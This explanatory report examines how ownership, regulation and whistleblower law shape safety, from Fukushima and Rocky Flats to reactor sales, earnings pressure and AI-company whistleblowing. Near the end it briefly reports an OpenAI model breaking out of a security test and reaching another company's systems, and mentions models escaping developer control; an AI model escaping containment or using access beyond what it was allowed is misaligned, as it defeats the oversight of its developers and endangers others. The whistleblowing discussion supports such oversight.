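Managers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a more precise warning than any of these investors. In 2008 engineers used a 2002 government earthquake assessment to estimate that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could hit the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 meters above the sea. Managers asked for more study of the assessment and did not build new defenses. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami of up to 15 meters flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

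This estimate passes the test for hindsight better than most warnings because it gave a place and a height. For almost three years, somebody who believed it could have built a wall or moved the backup generators to higher ground. It is harder to decide whether a reasonable manager should have believed it, and Japanese courts have disagreed on this.

TEPCO's shareholders brought a derivative suit against former executives. On July 13, 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen (about $92 billion at 2025 exchange rates). According to Johnston's *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima* (2022), this was the first time a court had held former TEPCO managers liable for the Fukushima accident. The award was thought to be the largest ever in a Japanese civil case (AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict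 against Fukushima operator ex-bosses*, 2025).

No individual could pay a quarter of that sum, so most of it would add nothing to the deterrent. A high chance of losing what they have might frighten managers, but later events in the case made such a loss look less likely.

On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court canceled the award, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The judges did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the criminal acquittals of two of the executives (CNIC, *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*). A third, former chairman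 Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024, and his heirs replaced him in the shareholders' case. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, said they would appeal to the Supreme Court (Nuclear Engineering International).

If the High Court's reasoning stands, it creates a problem for any board facing a rare disaster, because evidence about such events is usually uncertain and managers who ask for more study can seem reasonable for years. An inexpensive precaution would have made sense long before anyone was sure about the tsunami, but the shareholders had to show that the executives were legally at fault for not taking one.

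An independent commission created by Japan's parliament reached a harsher conclusion much sooner. It reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and that regulators had become too close to the company they were supposed to supervise. The commission was judging institutions, so it did not have to decide what each executive owed to shareholders. But parliament had not corrected the regulators' weakness before the accident either.

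Evacuees are still suing separately. On September 2, 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay 103 of them about 90 million yen, an average of roughly 870,000 yen each, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The court did not hold the government responsible, relying on a 2022 Supreme Court decision that the accident might well have happened even if the government had ordered TEPCO to prepare, because the real earthquake was much larger than the one in the assessment. A wall designed for the 2008 estimate might therefore have failed, though watertight rooms for the backup power might still have kept the reactors cool.

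## Do publicly or privately owned plants have the better safety record?

Government-owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States break environmental rules somewhat more often than similar private ones, and regulators are less likely to fine them for it. The evidence covers thousands of facilities, but most of the government-owned ones belong to local bodies, and the violations are routine. Nobody has comparable figures for disasters. Among private owners, pressure to meet profit forecasts seems to lead to more injuries, though an owner who loses money whenever a plant stops also has good reason to prevent breakdowns.

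Large comparisons avoid one weakness of accident histories, which leave out the plants where nothing went wrong. Their terms can be confusing, though, because a "publicly owned" plant belongs to a government, while a "public company" is a private firm whose shares trade on a stock exchange. "Government-owned" and "listed" are clearer terms.

### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The same environmental laws apply to a city's power plant and a company's, so researchers can compare how well each obeys them. *When Governments Regulate Governments*, by Konisky and Teodoro, does this with federal records. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

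The researchers chose these industries because their public and private facilities, such as hospitals, do much the same work, which avoids comparing a city incinerator with a company's aluminum smelter. They adjusted for other differences, including each facility's size, past violations, and state, and poverty and unemployment in its county.

| Outcome | Facilities | Government-owned compared with private | Statistically significant? |
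|---|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation during the year | Power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | Power plants and hospitals | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations | Water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations | Water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a violation | Power plants and hospitals | 1% less likely | No |
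| A fine after a violation | Power plants and hospitals | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a violation | Water utilities | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are smaller than the percentages make them look. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation in a given year, so a 20% increase means roughly one extra facility in every hundred. A typical government-owned water utility would commit one extra health violation every 50 years.

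A health violation means that the water contained too much of a contaminant or the utility skipped a required treatment. It may result from a dirty river that no manager could have cleaned up. A monitoring violation means that staff failed to take, analyze or report samples as the law requires, which is mostly a failure of management. The gap between government-owned and private utilities was widest for monitoring violations, at about one extra every five or six years. Although a missed sample doesn't make anyone ill directly, it can leave the utility and its regulator unaware of contamination that will.

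The result may not extend to other industries. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reported under the Clean Air Act, government-owned ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group. In 2008, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec had concluded that ownership made little difference to how well water systems followed the rules. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 figures do show several differences by ownership, and that those figures broadly agree with their own after allowing for the different methods.

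### Why fines have less effect on governments

Konisky and Teodoro explain the difference by comparing the cost of obeying a rule with the expected cost of breaking it. New equipment costs a city and a company the same, but the company can often recover the money by raising its prices or, if it is a monopoly, by asking a state commission to approve higher bills. A city's managers have to persuade politicians to raise rates, and those politicians answer to the voters who pay them. Breaking the rule also costs the company more, because regulators are more likely to punish it and it may lose customers and share value.

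Suppose a filter costs $1 million and the fine for not installing it is $3 million. A company that skips the filter has a 40% chance of being fined, and a fine would also cost it $1 million in lost business. Its expected cost of breaking the rule is 0.4 × $4 million = $1.6 million, so it buys the filter. A city that skips the filter has a 30% chance of being fined and would lose no business, so its expected cost is 0.3 × $3 million = $0.9 million. The city's managers would pay $500,000 to avoid the political trouble of raising the money, so for them the filter in effect costs $1.5 million, and they don't buy it.

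A larger fine would change the city's calculation, but taxpayers or customers would have to pay it. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, point out that these are the people the regulator is supposed to protect. A regulator can threaten to close a company that keeps breaking the law, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not realistically close the Navy. Regulators may also sympathize with fellow officials who are short of money, or worry that politicians will overturn the penalty.

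This last worry goes back to Wilson and Rachal's *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977). They thought that one agency would often struggle to change another's behavior, because agencies have allies among legislators, judges and interest groups. They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible" (quoted in Konisky and Teodoro). People who wanted strict regulation might therefore have to let private companies run plants day to day.

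The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer, offers a well-known example of a political appeal. In the 1970s, it was building the Tellico Dam when the government listed the snail darter, a small local fish, as endangered. According to the Cato Institute, the TVA argued in court that Congress could not have wanted the Endangered Species Act to block the dam, since it had approved money for the project every year since 1967. The TVA lost, but Congress then exempted the dam from the law. Yearly appropriations are supposed to let legislators question a project, but here the TVA used them to defend itself against another agency's rules.

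Private firms also appeal to politicians, and sometimes succeed. The nuclear industry got Congress to limit its liability in 1957, before most of its reactors existed. Agencies and firms therefore probably differ only in degree, depending on how much support each has in the legislature.

The figures support only part of the theory. Regulators fined government-owned violators less often, but the gaps in other kinds of enforcement were small or uncertain. The records also don't show whether an agency appealed to politicians or what the regulator was thinking. Konisky and Teodoro recommend case studies to find out. Another possibility is that governments run the facilities that are hardest to run well, such as hospitals for patients whom private hospitals don't want. The researchers adjusted for local poverty, but that may not account for the whole difference.

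### How far the comparison reaches

Local governments owned more than 90% of the 4,329 government-owned facilities. Their managers answer to city councils and local boards, which rarely have anything like GAO or an inspector general. Only 137 of the facilities were federal. These also tended to break the rules more often than private ones, so the problem probably isn't limited to local governments. But the federal sample is too small, and its facilities too ordinary, to represent weapons plants or NASA.

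The most dangerous federal sites have few private counterparts. In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst (2001) judged the Energy Department's nuclear sites to be the worst hazardous-waste problem in the country. No company was making plutonium for bombs on its own account, so there is no private record to compare with theirs. Davies and Probst also found that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious violation of the Clean Water Act. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all major facilities were public. They also warned that government data on pollution were "woefully inadequate".

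Violation counts are also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, because they can include lapses as minor as a late report and can miss a dam that is about to fail. Frequent violations could be a sign of careless management that will eventually cause something worse, but the study did not test this.

Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatization, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. If managers' main obstacle is getting the money for new equipment, grants might do as much good as privatization. In the filter example, a $700,000 grant would reduce the city's cost from $1.5 million to $0.8 million, even if raising the rest caused just as much political trouble, and the city would then buy the filter.

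### Reactors that changed owners

Another way to study ownership is to compare the same plants before and after they are sold. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would save money by neglecting safety.

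*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) estimates how selling a reactor affects its safety by comparing changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every reactor. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect of a sale would be a reduction of 0.2 a year (0.5 minus 0.3). The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

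Safety improved after the sales. In an account for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses for workers. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The result is more impressive because the sold reactors also produced more electricity, and a reactor that runs for more hours has more opportunities to go wrong.

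Hausman thinks the new owners took more care because breakdowns cost them more. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour and costs $20 per megawatt-hour to run, it earns $20 on each of the 24,000 megawatt-hours it produces in a day, or $480,000, and an unplanned shutdown stops that income. Price-regulated utilities could often pass much of that loss on to their customers.

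Lei and Tsai (2019) reexamined the unplanned shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less certain effect than previously estimated. It was no longer statistically significant when they used only the years before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. The typical sale took place in about 2001, so better management should have reduced shutdowns well before 2008. However, leaving out years also makes any estimate less precise, so this test could have missed a real but modest effect.

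Hausman (2019) answered these criticisms in *Comment*, a two-page reply in the same journal. The dispute leaves the claimed improvement in doubt, at least for unplanned shutdowns, since Lei and Tsai did not examine fires or radiation doses. But neither side found the decline in safety that the policymakers had feared.

The sales provide very little evidence about government ownership, because most of the sellers, like the buyers, were investor-owned companies. One exception was the New York Power Authority, a state body, which sold two reactors in 2000. For most of the reactors, the sale replaced one set of shareholders with another whose profits depended more on keeping the plant running. The sales are therefore a test of profit pressure, which does not seem to have done the harm that people expected.

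That conclusion covers only small and fairly common failures. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. A hundred reactors running for ten years would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one. If careless owners doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 82%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of which risk was correct. Hausman has to assume that plants with more minor events also have a higher risk of disaster. At Davis-Besse, corrosion ate through six inches of steel without setting off an alarm, and a count of fires and shutdowns would not include a hidden fault like that while it grew.

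Hausman also argues that the improvement depends on a strict regulator. Owners have a financial incentive to avoid safety problems because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close an unsafe reactor. Without strict rules, that incentive would be too weak, because limited liability leaves owners with too little to lose from a very large accident. The incentive also weakens when a plant is about to close permanently, since an owner with no future profits to protect may skip repairs.

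### Injuries and earnings forecasts

Profit pressure looks more harmful when it comes from the stock market's focus on quarterly earnings. Analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and investors can react sharply to a narrow miss. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share. A manager who expects to fall a cent short can try to close the gap by postponing training or asking people to work faster.

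Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for the effects of pressure to meet earnings forecasts in injury reports that employers had filed with the federal workplace-safety agency from 2002 to 2011. The data included more than 35,000 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 companies. They singled out companies that had met the forecast exactly or beaten it by no more than two cents a share, because managers of such companies have often strained to reach it.

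At the median workplace of these companies, about 1 worker in 24 had a reported injury during the year, compared with 1 in 27 elsewhere, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel put the gap at about 12% after adjusting for other differences. Injuries were more common where output per worker had risen and where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision.

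A busy year could also raise both earnings and injuries, but companies that comfortably beat their forecasts were presumably busy too, and they had fewer injuries than those that barely beat them. The more serious limitation is that Caskey and Ozel left out regulated industries, so the result may not apply to a utility with a government inspector on site.

Managers seem to take more care over safety when injuries cost the company more. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries and in states where injuries raise insurance costs more. It was also weaker among companies that relied on government contracts, because agencies often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. A government can therefore influence safety at a private plant by being its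 customer, without owning or regulating it.

Government ownership does not necessarily remove the pressure to meet earnings targets. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2021 study of Chinese state-owned companies, which released more toxic gas when they were under this pressure. They seem to have saved money by cutting back on pollution control.

Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies with more analysts following them had fewer injuries, particularly where internal governance was weak and unions were rare. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts' questions could help in general even if a forecast that is just within reach tempts managers to cut corners.

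### Private equity buyouts

A company can escape quarterly forecasts by leaving the stock market. One way to do this is a private equity buyout, in which an investment firm buys the whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and tries to sell it at a profit several years later. The need to pay the debt might lead the new owner to cut safety spending.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell after investment firms bought listed companies. The study matched federal injury surveys to 244 companies bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared their workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry. According to a 2020 version of the paper, yearly injuries fell by between 0.74 and 1.00 per 100 workers, or 11% to 15% of the rate before the buyout. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least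 until the fourth.

Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations after buyouts, so the new owners do not seem to have improved the injury figures by hiding injuries. Most of the job losses were at workplaces where injuries were already rare, so the improvement did not come simply from eliminating dangerous jobs.

The improvement was not measurably linked to replacing the board's chair, adding directors or giving the investment firm's executives seats on the board. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information, in some cases about safety, and watched operations more closely at every level. If they were right, closer monitoring of the factory floor mattered more than formal changes to the board. At Boeing, too, a new safety committee and many reports did not prevent the door plug accident.

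The end of pressure for quarterly results may also have helped. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shares had traded often. In an early draft of *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) found no decline after buyouts of companies that were already private. In the later version, they call any conclusion about short-term pressure speculative, because listed and private companies differ in many other ways.

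Private equity owners may care about injuries partly because a good safety record makes a company easier to sell. Companies whose injuries fell more after a buyout were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for the investment firm to sell its stake. Injuries fell less after the buyouts that relied most on debt.

### Pollution by listed and unlisted firms

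Private equity owners did not have the same advantage with pollution. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) compared American firms' greenhouse-gas records from 2007 to 2016, allowing for industry, location, size and output, among other things. Independent private firms, which had neither listed shares nor a private equity owner, polluted less than listed firms and were less likely to incur EPA penalties. Companies owned by private equity firms were no different from listed ones.

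One reason for the contrast with injuries may be that injuries cost the company money. An injury stops production and can raise the company's insurance premiums, so an owner who wants to sell at a good price has a reason to prevent it. Greenhouse gases harm people all over the world but, without a tax or a limit, cost the company that emits them almost nothing. By the same reasoning, owners would be more careful about a fire inside the plant than about a gas release that mainly threatened the neighbors.

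It is harder to explain why independent firms polluted less. Their owners may live nearby and care what the neighbors think, or they may feel less pressure to grow. The firms may also have chosen cleaner work within the same industry, which the adjustments might have missed. Greenhouse gases are an odd measure of safety, since they do not poison anyone near the plant. The EPA penalties are more relevant because they concern broken rules.

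American coal mines offer some support for the idea that local ties encourage owners to run safer operations. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety got worse under listed owners, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. This trade-off was concentrated where the previous private owner had stronger ties to the community, and in companies whose shareholders probably found it hardest to monitor managers. Better information might therefore help, and listed mine owners reduced injuries and citations after the Dodd-Frank Act made them include safety records in their financial reports.

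Shive and Forster found that listed firms had lower emissions where mutual funds owned more of the shares and where boards were larger. They suggest that closer oversight reduces pollution. But mutual funds may prefer to buy cleaner companies, in which case their votes and questions would not have reduced emissions.

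## Who raises the alarm first?

Engineers or operators usually know about a danger before any legislator, director or shareholder does. But in corporate fraud, the only field where anyone has carefully counted who raised the alarm, employees revealed about one case in six. Shareholders revealed far fewer, and journalists, regulators and short sellers revealed many of the rest. American law also tends to do more for an insider who reports a fraud than for one who reports a danger.

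### Who reveals corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied American companies with at least $750 million in assets whose investors had filed securities class actions between 1996 and 2004. They excluded suits that courts dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million, since many of these have little merit, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to work out who first revealed it.

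In roughly a third of the cases, the company itself disclosed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. In the other 152, somebody else forced the disclosure.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
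| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Shareholders rarely raised the alarm, even though the frauds were costing them money. Dyck and colleagues think this is partly because shareholders have to search for evidence in documents that the managers wrote, while employees come across it at work. Journalists did better in the biggest cases, revealing almost a quarter of frauds when the researchers gave more weight to those with larger fines and settlements.

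The figure for employees is probably too low, because an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator. The researchers also credited whoever started the scandal, who was not always the famous whistleblower. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not the executive Sherron Watkins.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the health-care cases but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other features of the industries, though hospital staff may simply find false bills easier to recognize.

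Those who won such cases collected $46.7 million on average, but most whistleblowers got no reward. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly because they spoke up. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 promised employees more protection, but the researchers found no sign that it brought more of them forward. They had only about two years of data after the law passed.

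### The frauds nobody finds

These shares describe only the frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many went undetected, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed companies. All of them needed new auditors, and journalists and short sellers also examined them closely.

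Suppose this extra scrutiny exposed old frauds at 6% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed them at 2% of other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of the frauds (2 ÷ 6). The true share may be lower, because the extra scrutiny could have missed some too.

The best estimate from the real data is that about a third of fraud is detected, though the share ranges from 29% to 52% depending on how misconduct is defined. Dividing the observed rate of fraud by the share detected gives the true rate, so an observed rate of 3.3% a year would imply a true rate of 10%. The researchers estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a margin of error from 7% to 14%.

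The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies support this, since the clients had not corrected their accounts unusually often before the collapse. If they were more dishonest, ordinary scrutiny works better than estimated.

### Why danger is different

Fraud leaves evidence in a company's accounts, which auditors, analysts and short sellers examine as part of their work, while evidence of a weak joint or a sticking valve is in test records that few outsiders see. Insiders may therefore matter more for exposing safety problems than for exposing fraud.

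Insiders who report a danger may have more trouble convincing anyone than those who report accounting fraud. People who falsify accounts generally know they are doing it, whereas the managers who overruled the Challenger engineers apparently believed the launch was safe. An insider who reports a danger is often giving one side of a technical disagreement, and may be wrong.

A safety problem gets into the fraud data only if investors sue over it, as they did with Northeast Utilities. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the company's Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, objected that workers were moving all of a reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool at each refueling, which the plant's license did not allow. He petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in August 1995. By the following spring all three Millstone reactors had shut down, and one never restarted. The case would not be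 in the data if the company's share price had held up.

There seems to be no equivalent study of who first reveals safety defects. The closest evidence comes from car recalls. Manufacturers start most recalls before the regulator opens an investigation, but the public records rarely show who inside the company found the fault or how long managers knew about it.

Some engineers at General Motors knew for about a decade that an ignition switch could slip out of position and cut power to the airbags. The problem came out through a lawsuit by a dead driver's family, whose engineer discovered that GM had changed the part without changing its number. The recall began in February 2014, and GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

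Aviation shows how much insiders will report when they have little to fear. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Most reports concern everyday errors, but these could alert a regulator to a confusing instrument before it causes a crash.

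### Where an insider can go

| Who | What the law protects them for reporting | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Most federal employees | Lawbreaking, gross waste or mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Usually none |
| Employees of listed companies | Fraud on investors, violations of SEC rules and some other kinds of fraud | 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million |
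| Employees of federal contractors | Much the same as federal employees, if the problem concerns the contract | 15% to 30% of what the government recovers for false claims |

Federal employees have the best protection for reporting a danger even if it breaks no law. They can report it to an inspector general, to Congress or, if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its disclosure, to the press.

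In July 2003, during an alert about possible hijackings, the air marshal Robert MacLean learned that his agency was canceling marshals' overnight missions to save on hotel bills. After an agent in the inspector general's office told him that nothing could be done, he went to a reporter. Several members of Congress objected, and within 24 hours the agency put the marshals back on the flights. The agency fired MacLean in 2006, and it took until 2015 for the Supreme Court to rule that his disclosure qualified for whistleblower protection.

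Secrecy narrows these routes. An employee may show classified material only to people cleared to see it, such as an inspector general or certain committee members. The main whistleblower law does not cover staff of the intelligence agencies. If they report an urgent concern, their inspector general has 14 days to judge whether it is credible, and the agency head then has seven more to send it to Congress. An agency can also end an employee's career by withdrawing their security clearance, since someone like a weapons engineer can do little work without one. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot reconsider that decision.

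To be protected by Sarbanes-Oxley, an engineer at a listed company has to connect the danger to investors. This is easier if the company has misled investors about the danger than if it has never mentioned it, as is also true in investors' own lawsuits. Separate laws protect people who make safety complaints in nuclear power, aviation, railroads and some other industries. The stronger protection in the Dodd-Frank Act applies only to people who report to the SEC, which gives an employee who fears retaliation a reason to bypass the board, even when the board could fix the problem fastest.

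Contractors' employees can also sue under the False Claims Act, but the reward depends on how much money the government lost, not on the danger. The government can recover three times its loss. If a contractor billed $10 million for tests it never did, the government could recover $30 million, and the whistleblower's share would be $4.5 million to $9 million. If the missing tests cost $100,000, the share would be at most $90,000 plus part of any fixed penalties, even if the tests were for a valve whose failure could kill a hundred people. The complaint also stays sealed while the Justice Department investigates, often for years, so people living near a dangerous plant may not hear about the problem during that time.

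Newsroom America reported that a Senate bill to expand contractors' protections was on the House's schedule for November 30, 2026.

A 2015 law lets the road-safety regulator reward employees who report vehicle defects. In 2021 the regulator paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported failing engines five years earlier. The money came from penalties for slow and inadequate recalls, so there would have been no reward if Hyundai had fixed the engines as soon as the engineer complained.

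### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owned it, and Rockwell International, a publicly traded aerospace company, ran it from 1975. A warning about the plant reached the FBI, although in principle it could have reached Congress through the department or reached Rockwell's shareholders through the company's board.

In 1982 Rockwell planned to mix toxic sludge from the plant's waste ponds with cement and store it as solid blocks, known as "pondcrete". James Stone, an engineer at the plant, reviewed the process and predicted that the blocks would fall apart because the pipes would not deliver an even mixture. Rockwell went ahead, and laid Stone off in March 1986. The government later alleged that Rockwell knew by October 1986 that many blocks were soft. The Energy Department found out in May 1988, when some blocks began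 to leak.

Stone had gone to the FBI in June 1987 with about 2,300 pages of documents. On June 6, 1989, about 75 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. Plutonium production stopped later that year and never resumed, and Rockwell lost the contract. In 1992 the company pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, about 0.15% of a year's sales.

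Rocky Flats had two overseers, the department and Rockwell's shareholders, but the arrangement weakened oversight by both. The department covered Rockwell's operating costs, paid it performance bonuses and generally reimbursed its contractors for civil penalties, so shareholders had little reason to worry about waste. Department officials also needed Rockwell to keep producing, a conflict that GAO had described in 1981. When Rockwell and an earlier contractor settled with the plant's neighbors for $375 million in 2016, the federal government covered the cost.

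After the guilty plea, a House subcommittee investigated why prosecutors had charged no individuals. By then the plant had contaminated the soil and water around it.

Stone sued Rockwell under the False Claims Act, and a jury awarded about $4.2 million after tripling. Stone's share might have been $600,000 to $1 million, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that Stone was entitled to none of it. Stone had predicted that the blocks would fail because of the pipes. The soft blocks were made after Stone left, and they failed because a foreman used too little cement. Managers could still have acted on the warning by testing a few blocks from each batch. A law that rewards only people who get the cause right will discourage the early warnings that are most useful for safety.

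### Employees of AI companies

People who build advanced AI face a similar problem, because many of the dangers they worry about are not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote publicly that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns.

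California responded with Senate Bill 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow safety plans. California already protected people who report lawbreaking, so any employee can report a company that breaks these rules. Employees who work on serious safety risks can also report a "catastrophic risk" to the state attorney general or a federal authority even if nobody has broken a law.

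To meet the threshold for catastrophic risk, a danger has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An accident as deadly as the Challenger disaster, which killed seven people, would not qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person, and that employees may keep quiet because they cannot tell whether a new kind of risk meets SB 53's threshold.

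Large developers must also let these safety employees report anonymously inside the company. Managers have to update the employee every month and the board every quarter. These reports could matter in a shareholder lawsuit. Boeing's directors escaped liability for the door plug accident partly because the warnings they received were too general. An engineer's report that a specific model had bypassed its safeguards would be much harder to dismiss as an ordinary business risk, and directors would at least have to ask what managers were doing about it.

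The penalties are weak and the coverage is incomplete. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, an amount that even the smallest large developer earns in about ten minutes. An employee who sues and wins can get damages and legal fees, which should be a stronger deterrent. The law doesn't cover contractors, who often test models for dangerous behavior. A California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill.

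No federal law fills these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect anyone in the industry who reports a "substantial and specific" danger, the standard that already applies to federal employees. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would offer nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. Congress had apparently passed neither by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years, which could include parts of California's law.

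The difference between the standards would have mattered in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this could probably have reported it under Grassley's bill as a specific danger to the public, but California's catastrophic-risk rule would have required reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

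Insiders without legal protection can still get legislators' attention, usually by resigning first. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that within days senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, which people close to the talks said was largely a response to the resignation. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

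Employees who stay take a bigger risk. In October, three fired OpenAI employees said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the documents an employee would need to prove a danger are often ones the company has good reasons to keep secret.

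## How do the two channels work for AI?

Ordinary shareholders cannot replace the board at OpenAI or Anthropic, two leading American AI developers. A nonprofit foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and a trust and the founders choose Anthropic's. Congress funds the military's AI and can question the companies that supply it. But almost nine months after a strike killed about 120 children at an Iranian school, the Pentagon had not released its findings, and AI's role in the strike was still in dispute.

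### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge and investors had no right to elect directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a board seat.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They accused him of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who wanted to leave, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to go. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. The board agreed five days after dismissing him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave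 up their seats.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it without consulting anyone. A chemical company that dismissed a plant manager would still have the plant, but an AI laboratory can lose most of its value if its researchers leave. The staff and Microsoft could therefore undo the decision without a vote.

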